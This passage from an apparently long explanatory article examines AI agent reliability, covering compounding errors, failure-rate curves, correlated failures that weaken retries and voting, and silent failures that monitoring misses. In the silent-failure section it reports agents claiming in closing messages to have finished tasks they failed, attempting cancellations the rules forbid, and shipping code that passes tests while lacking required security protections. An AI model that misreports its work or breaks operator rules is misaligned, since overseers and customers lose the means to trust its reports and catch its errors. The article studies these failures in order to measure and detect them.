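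The researchers chose the errors themselves, so this is good evidence that past errors cause new ones. Comparing ordinary runs couldn't show that, because a run with many early mistakes may simply involve harder sums.

Larger models were much better at handling long tasks, but not at handling earlier mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. They did not test this explanation directly.

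The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because reinforcement learning, like DAgger, trains a model on situations it reaches itself. Another possible reason is that these models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. In models without such training, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect, while telling them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

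An agent with tools can't always avoid further mistakes by ignoring its earlier steps. A model can redo a sum from the start, but a refund agent that ignores the payment it has just made may pay the customer twice. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out much of what goes wrong in real agent work, though they also report signs of self-conditioning in ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop.

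### One unusual tool call after another

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in AI agents. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools for email, spreadsheets, databases and other software. Lee focused on the 515 combinations of model and task that had both successes and failures, so that neither the model nor the task could explain the difference in outcome.

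For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, and counted a call to any other tool as off-path. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, one off-path call raised the chance that the next would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Successful runs kept closer to the listed tools than failed runs did, but the difference was too small to detect in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift into failure and that each off-path call makes another more likely.

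But an off-path call is only an unusual choice of tool, and it may be a sensible one. An agent that opens a file with a less common program will probably need that program again for the next step. The results support this explanation, because an off-path call raised the chance of another by 20.7 points even in runs that succeeded, compared with 24.7 points in runs that failed.

Something could also go wrong first and lead the agent to turn to unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run might affect both the choice of tools and the outcome. The gap appears late partly because of how it is measured, since all runs have used only a few tools near the start and have had little chance to differ.

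Lee estimates that if the third of runs with the least typical tool use were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would use tools as typically as successful runs do, and that their chance of success would rise accordingly.

The study also leaves out most failures. In 1,485 of the 2,286 combinations with three complete runs, the agent failed all three times. Only about 15% of failed runs belonged to the mixed combinations that Lee analyzed.

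### Does success fall faster than steady errors would predict?

If mistakes compound, we might expect success rates to fall especially fast as tasks get longer. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report this pattern in *Beyond pass@1*, based on 23,392 runs by ten open models. Their 396 tasks ranged from "short" ones, which take a person up to five minutes, to "very long" ones, which take two hours or more. They compare the results with a geometric prediction, which assumes that every step has the same independent chance of failing. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones in a row, a model that succeeds on a share *p* of short tasks should succeed on *p*⁴ of long ones.

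Two models, for example, did worse than predicted. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, compared with a predicted 33.0% for long tasks. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones, compared with a predicted 28.6% for medium tasks, assuming they are twice as long as short ones.

The full results don't support the general claim. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones. The long-task rate is far above the prediction of 0.763⁴, or about 34%. Averaging the models' rates before taking the fourth power makes that prediction too low, but calculating each model's prediction separately and then averaging still gives only about 46%. Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than predicted from their short-task rates. Of the other two, GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only about two points,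 well within its margin of error.

The results on medium tasks are closer to the claim, with average success of 59.8% against a prediction of about 62%. But on very long tasks success rose slightly, to 52.1%, when any further decay should have lowered it.

The factor of four is also an assumption. A long task (30 minutes to two hours) takes a person at least six times as long as a short one, and using that factor would make the prediction even lower. The factor varies widely if length is measured in the agent's steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

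Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. They read this as evidence that one mistake leads to another, but it could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Researchers have disagreed about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the likelihood stays constant. Using METR's data, he measured a task's length by the time it takes a human and assumed that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of that work. This chance is known in survival analysis as the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive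 decay, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Under the model, the longest task on which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, which gives a prediction of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

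In February 2026, a further analysis of METR's data changed his mind, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains. It used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

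The choice of curve matters a great deal to an operator who needs high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the longest task with 99% success is about 52 seconds of human work if *k* is 1, and about 3 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its estimate of the longest task with 99% success is about 20 times as long. Ord calls these high-reliability estimates deeply uncertain.

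### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling rate

A falling curve of this kind does not necessarily mean that the failure rate falls within any task. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of completing each ten minutes of work without failing on an easy task, and a 50% chance on a hard one. These chances never change.

| Task length | Success, easy | Success, hard | Success, all tasks | Apparent failure rate in the last ten minutes |
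|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 20 minutes | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 40 minutes | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The last column compares each success rate with the one above it to give an apparent failure rate. This rate falls from 30% to 16% because the agent fails most hard tasks early, so the remaining successes are increasingly on easy ones. The drop doesn't show that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. The apparent rate can fall even if the failure rate rises within every task. If the failure rate climbs over the four periods from 5% to 8% on easy tasks and from 55% to 85% on hard ones, the apparent rate still drops from 30% to about 11%.

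Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 can come from tasks whose own *k* is any number from 0.6 upward. So the curve rules out a failure rate that falls more steeply within a task than *k* = 0.6 implies, but is compatible with one that falls more gently, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because they can all produce exactly the same curve. METR's curve has the same ambiguity.

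Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, since they show how much tasks differ. In the example above, the chance of succeeding twice on a ten-minute task is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², or 53%, which equals the chance of succeeding once on a 20-minute task. Zhao proves that a constant failure rate within tasks always produces this match. If the rate rises within tasks, two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long. If it falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long.

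Zhao applied the method to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. Zhao did find evidence of a rising rate for several of the strongest models, but in the newer of two data releases that evidence disappeared when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are no harder than a ten-minute task, which METR's data cannot confirm.

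### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of small calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The short version has 24 steps, and the long version has the same 24 followed by 24 more. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs, but in only 573 of the 800 long runs.

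Three more experiments on new chains showed the same effect. The gap was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, and 31.5 points for gpt-oss-20b, which worked on chains of 48 and 96 steps. So the assumption failed for both models.

Earlier mistakes can't explain the extra failures, because Zhao counted a run as failed from its first wrong result. In one experiment, 1.8% of runs that were still correct after 18 steps failed during the next six if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused most of the difference for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, and researchers usually study problems with long inputs at far greater lengths.

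Failures also became more frequent as the long task went on, for at least some of the chains. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as reliable as the first. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't rely on the assumption about short and long tasks. Nobody knows whether the same holds for agents using tools.

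A rising failure rate is thus weak evidence of compounding mistakes, since the length of the task can raise the rate before the agent has made any. Sinha's experiment provides stronger evidence because it kept the length of the history fixed and changed only the errors in it. Task length and earlier mistakes may both raise the failure rate in the same run.

Restarting from a correct intermediate result removed most of the problem in Zhao's task. When the model received the true result of step 24 and did steps 25–48 as a separate task, its failure rate in each group of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the short version. The refund agent could similarly start a fresh run after refunding the right item, with a short record of what has been paid. But a person or a program has to check that record first, because a fresh run that starts from the kettle refund would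 still be based on the mistake.

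## Do retries and second opinions catch clustered failures?

Operators often try to make up for an unreliable agent by retrying failed requests, taking a vote across several runs, or having another model check the result. This redundancy works very well when failures are random and much less well when the same requests keep failing.

The table shows how many of a day's 10,000 requests still fail under each procedure for the same three versions of the refund agent, which each fail on 2% of runs.

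| Procedure | Random at 2% | Every unfamiliar request at 21% | 105 unfamiliar requests always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One retry after each failure | 4 | 23 | 106 |
| Majority of three runs | 12 | 60 | 108 |
| Majority of nine runs | 0 | 12 | 105 |

The retry row applies only if something detects every failure, such as an error message from the payment system. A retry then fails 2% of the time if errors are random, 11.5% if every unfamiliar request fails on 21% of runs, and 53% if 105 requests always fail. Voting doesn't require failures to be detected, but it takes three or nine runs per request, and the shop has to hold back each payment until the votes are counted.

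As in the five-nines study, voting concentrates the remaining failures. If unfamiliar requests fail on 21% of runs, they cause 57 of the 60 failures left after a majority vote of three runs.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Suppose two checkers review the same decisions and are wrong on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. Their error correlation, ρ, is 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as chance would produce, and positive if they coincide more often. It follows from the definition of correlation that both are wrong on a share

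*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

of the decisions. The first term is the overlap between independent errors, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds.

For two runs of the refund agent with a 21% failure rate on unfamiliar requests, ρ equals the ICC, about 0.097. The formula gives 0.0004 + 0.0019 = 0.0023, which matches the 23 double failures in the table. The correlation adds nearly five times as many double failures as chance alone produces. When failures are rare, *p*₁*p*₂ is tiny, so even a weak correlation can add far more double failures than chance does.

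For more than two voters, a common summary is the effective number of independent votes,

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this correlation in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Between runs of the same model, ρ averaged 0.679, so ten runs are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 votes. Adding runs can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is about 1.5. Between different models ρ was about 0.40, which makes ten votes worth about 2.2.

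Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 traders, while a single copy working alone scored 70.2%. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, so we can use it to calculate how precisely *n* runs measure an error rate, but not how often a majority vote will be right. That also depends on how accurate the voters are and how their errors are distributed.

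### Programs that fail together

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the output is whatever most of the programs return. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

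The programs then ran on a million further tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students worked separately but made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Some inputs were harder than others for everybody, so the programs could fail together without influencing each other.

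In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of N-version programming of misrepresenting their study. They had tested only one application, and they thought voting might still help, though less than the independence assumption implies. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion runs, which is too rare to check by testing.

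Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

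Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three averaged 131 failures. But one program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. Voting did not correct the mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

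Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether failures overlap more on edge cases, using 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. Their edge cases are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size, so they aren't necessarily unfamiliar to the models. A score for how far shared failures exceed chance rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But for a given correlation, this score grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge tests as ordinary ones. Roughly adjusting for this gives a correlation of about 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases, a much smaller rise.

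In the same study, a vote of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. No combination of models beat the best single model.

### Models from different companies

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another company's model may not catch an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when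 they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared weaknesses. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the formula above, the nine models provided 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

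A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers data labeling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. On another of Kohli's datasets, however, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, because weaker judges could outvote the strongest one.

### When every model is wrong

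When every model in a group answers a question wrong, neither a vote nor a program that picks which model to trust can return the right answer. If this happens on a share β of questions, neither method can be right on more than 1 − β of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this co-failure ceiling for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

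You can't calculate β from the error correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions, and their errors follow one of two patterns.

| Question | Wrong in pattern X | Wrong in pattern Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair of models shares exactly one error, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But the ceiling is 75% in pattern X and 100% in pattern Y. A majority vote reaches the ceiling in pattern X but gets only 25% of the questions right in pattern Y. An operator therefore has to count joint failures directly. Chen estimated β for the mathematics problems from pairwise correlations and got about 2%, less than half of the measured rate.

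Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, every model was wrong on ten. With enough models and only a few options, at least one will probably pick the right answer by luck. This raises the best score possible from choosing among their answers, but it helps only if something can identify the correct one. An agent has to produce its own actions, so its work is probably closer to the written format.

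### Agreement on false claims

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false claim. They tested 15 open models from five families, partly through probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was so small because about half of the false agreement came from *p*₁*p*₂, the term in the formula for two checkers that doesn't depend on the correlation. False agreement for individual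 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would gain more from measuring particular pairs than from choosing a different family.

This result may not carry over to checkers that rarely fail. The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims, so chance alone produced a lot of overlap. If two checkers are each wrong on 2% of claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share both get wrong from 0.75% to 0.55%, or by about a quarter.

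Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues define a consistency floor, a minimum rate of false agreement that can be calculated without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 < 72" with "61 > 72", so that exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

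For example, suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the true rate of false agreement is 10%. The floor misses the other four pairs, where at least one model is consistent, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. When both models do this, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip, it can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without the right answers.

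For the shop, the two claims might be "this customer should get cash" and "this customer should not get cash". If both checkers have learned to treat the new voucher as ordinary money, they will accept the first claim and reject the second every time, so the floor would be 0% even if they were wrong about every voucher.

When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30–78% of false agreement in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for 5–77%. Training a checker to be consistent can lower the floor without reducing the checker's errors, so a low floor is not evidence that two checkers share few mistakes. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

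### When voting helps

Voting helps when an agent's errors vary from run to run and the right answer is the most common one, even if it isn't the majority. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right on 45% of problems. The correct answer made up more than half of the attempts on only 20% of problems. On the other problems that voting got right, the correct answer was the most common because the wrong answers were scattered.

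Voting over more runs makes the result worse when the agent's most common answer is wrong. Suppose an agent gives the right answer on 40% of runs and the same wrong answer on the other 60%. A majority vote over three runs is right 35% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 27% of the time. If the 60% were split evenly among six different wrong answers, the most common answer over many runs would nearly always be right.

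Operators can make the runs vary more by raising the temperature, but raising it too far can reduce accuracy. When Begin and colleagues raised one model's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the error correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Operators can also mix different models of similar quality. In one of Chen's tests, groups of three such models beat three runs of the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

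Retries can succeed more often than voting if something other than the model can recognize a correct result. In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of problems, nearly twice the share that voting solved. Software tests can sometimes do this. In the shop, a program could check that a refund doesn't exceed the original payment, but that wouldn't catch a refund of the right amount in the wrong form.

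### When someone chooses the cases

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't limit the failure rate on cases that somebody has selected. The overall rate is an average over kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall failure rate = Σ *w*ᵍ*q*ᵍ

Here *w*ᵍ is the share of requests in group *g*, and *q*ᵍ is that group's failure rate. Someone who chooses which requests to send also chooses the weights *w*ᵍ, so they can, without changing the agent, raise the overall failure rate to the highest *q*ᵍ they can find.

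If errors are random, it doesn't matter which requests the agent receives, because every group fails at 2%. The refund agent with clustered failures also fails on 2% of ordinary traffic, but it fails on 21% of unfamiliar requests. An agent with a 2% overall failure rate could even fail every time on a group that makes up 2% of requests. Measuring more ordinary traffic makes the 2% estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how the agent handles kinds of request that never appear in that traffic.

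Knight and Leveson's experiment shows how much the choice of test cases can affect the failure rate, even without malicious intent. Each test represented an unusual radar event. Knight and Leveson suggest that a real program might run once a second and encounter such an event every ten minutes, or once in 600 runs. A program that fails on one test in 1,000, and never on routine data, would then fail on one run in 600,000.

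Redundancy has the same limit. Begin and colleagues note that agents with correlated errors have predictable blind spots that an adversary could exploit. If every unfamiliar request fails on 21% of runs, a majority vote of three runs reduces the refund agent's failure rate to 0.6% on ordinary traffic, but only to 11% on unfamiliar requests alone. If the failures instead come from 105 requests that always fail, the vote fails whenever somebody sends a request like those.

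## Why is silent degradation harder to notice than a crash?

A retry can correct a failure only if someone has detected it. If the shop's payment system goes down, the refund agent's next call returns an error message, and the operator learns within minutes what failed and where. If the agent instead refunds cash for a mug bought with the new voucher, the payment system reports success because the payment went through. The customer has no reason to complain. The mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, until an accountant finds that the vouchers and refunds don't match.

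A silent failure is a wrong result that arrives with no error message, crash or other signal, and silent degradation is a rise in the rate of silent failures over time. To find silent failures, somebody has to compare the agent's results with the correct ones. This takes time or money for every result checked, including the 98% that turn out to be right.

### Systems that look healthy from the inside

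Cloud engineers met this problem before language-model agents existed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, define a gray failure as one that at least one user of a system can observe while the system's own monitoring still shows it as healthy. "User" here includes other programs. There are four possible combinations:

| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
|---|---|---|
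| Monitoring shows no problem | Working, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| Monitoring shows a problem | Early warning or false alarm | Crash or other visible failure |

In one kind of incident on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a fault such as a driver bug cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, regular signals that the machine is running. These signals passed through software on the host computer rather than the broken network connection, so the detector recorded the machine as healthy until a customer reported the problem.

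Redundancy can make a gray failure worse. If a network switch crashes, traffic takes another route, but a switch that silently drops some data stays in use. Suppose a request involves *m* transfers, each through one of *n* switches chosen at random. The chance that the request passes through a particular switch at least once is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*, which is 99.7% for 20 transfers and four switches. One bad switch can then delay nearly every request, and adding switches makes it more likely that one is bad.

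Many gray failures eventually become visible. A program that leaks memory, for example, slows down and then crashes, and the detector registers the crash. The refund agent's mistake with vouchers never leads to a crash, so the agent could go on paying cash for years.

Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Huang and colleagues attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, but they give no count. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Users often reported that a model was returning bad output. However, 45.9% of the AI services were still in development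 or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so the gap may partly reflect how new the products were.

### Error messages and wrong values

An agent can notice that something has gone wrong, but it does so much more reliably when a tool returns an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had six models attempt 24 multi-step tasks and planned a single fault for four in five runs. Some faults, such as a timeout or a missing tool, produced an error message. In others, the tool returned a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20–60%.

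Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault, partly because the simulated tools produce errors of their own. A wrong value raised the rate by 32 points over that baseline, about half as much as an error message did. Telling agents to check every result made no difference.

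The wrong values did not clearly stop agents from completing their tasks, but Kraishan altered only what the agents saw, not the underlying records. An agent that writes a mistake into those records does more lasting damage.

### How often are agents' failures silent?

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied silent mistakes in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's rules forbid some cancellations, but the cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists. An agent that breaks the rules therefore gets the same confirmation as one that follows them.

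The agent, GPT-4o mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each and succeeded on 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had returned an error. This figure includes runs where the agent omitted a required change and runs where it made a forbidden one, so it isn't the share of failures in which a tool confirmed a wrong change.

The failures also clustered by task. In Reddy and colleagues' figures for repeated runs, a task that failed once had about an 82% chance of failing again, compared with 70% if failures were random.

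Whether a mistake is silent depends on the tools as well as the agent. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden changes and return an error, so the same kind of mistake would be easy to spot there.

GPT-4o mini is a cheap model from 2024, and the 78% may not hold for stronger ones. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 61.2% of runs in the same airline tasks. When Reddy and colleagues added a program that checks proposed changes against the rules, it blocked at least one change in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs. Such programs sometimes block permitted changes too. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, but the number of blocked runs doesn't show what share of its failures were silent.

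*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers more models and uses a different measure. It examines 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and counts a failed run as a false success if the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed the task. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, about 47% in retail and only 3% in telecom. By model, they ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

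In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed. Advani suggests this may explain the low figure but notes that telecom is the only set of tasks of this type. The classification relied on set phrases in the closing message, and manual checks agreed with it in 91.5% of sampled failures.

A third measure gives a much lower figure. *Thinkingbox*, a test of agents on business workflows described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), assigns each failure to one main category. On average, only 10.3% of failures were changes that went through but left the records wrong. In about 80%, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed look-up.

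| Study | What it counts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Wrong final database with no tool error | 78% |
| Advani | Closing message claims success | 36% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | A change goes through but leaves the wrong result | 10% |

The categories overlap. In the business workflows, agents sometimes carried on as if a failed action had succeeded. A monitor could pick up the error in the log of such a run, but the customer reads only that the refund is on its way. Before using any of these figures, an operator therefore needs to ask whether the engineer or the customer would see a signal.

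### Code that works but isn't safe

Software can fail silently when its tests don't cover the property that matters. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, programs that organize a model's steps and divide work among roles such as planner and reviewer. Automatic security checks flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable runs, all with code that had passed the available functional tests. After manual review, 170 counted as silent failures.

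In 82 of these, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a protection that an attacker could bypass. In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

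The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to find more examples of particular patterns and reviewed only code that the automatic checks had flagged. All seven frameworks ran GPT-4o mini. Similar weaknesses appeared across frameworks, as we would expect if the weaknesses came from the shared model or the shared tasks.

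### When an error becomes a plausible report

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a personal assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries through messaging apps. Wu, who owns and operates the agent, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in which the system failed while its automated checks passed. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. For months, 67 of the checks had been running empty code, so they passed whatever happened.

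Wu calls a system fail-plausible if it turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail. A logging mistake then put the error messages into a file that should have contained notes for a nightly summary. The language model, told to look for connections among the notes, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the owner as a routine report.

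With an ordinary gray failure, a person who looks at the output can often see that something is missing. A fail-plausible system instead produces a report that looks complete. In one incident, an assistant received a list of research papers related to its owner's work and announced a software release that had never happened.

Wu puts four of the 22 incidents in this class, though in one of them an ordinary script produced the false output. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The other 18 incidents had more familiar causes, such as a job that nobody had scheduled. The failure that went unnoticed for 60 days was in a backup. The operating system was denying access to the backup disk and to the diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal.

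The study covers one system, and its owner both ran it and classified the failures. It includes only silent incidents, so it can't show what share of all failures are silent. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. But the cases came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems. An outage that engineers fix in ten minutes is unlikely to appear in these, so the sample probably contains too few crashes.

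### How many results does somebody have to check?

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, and the shop looks for such a rise by grading a random sample of finished requests. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of outcomes needed:

*N* ≥ ((*z*₁₋α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₁₋β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/δ)²

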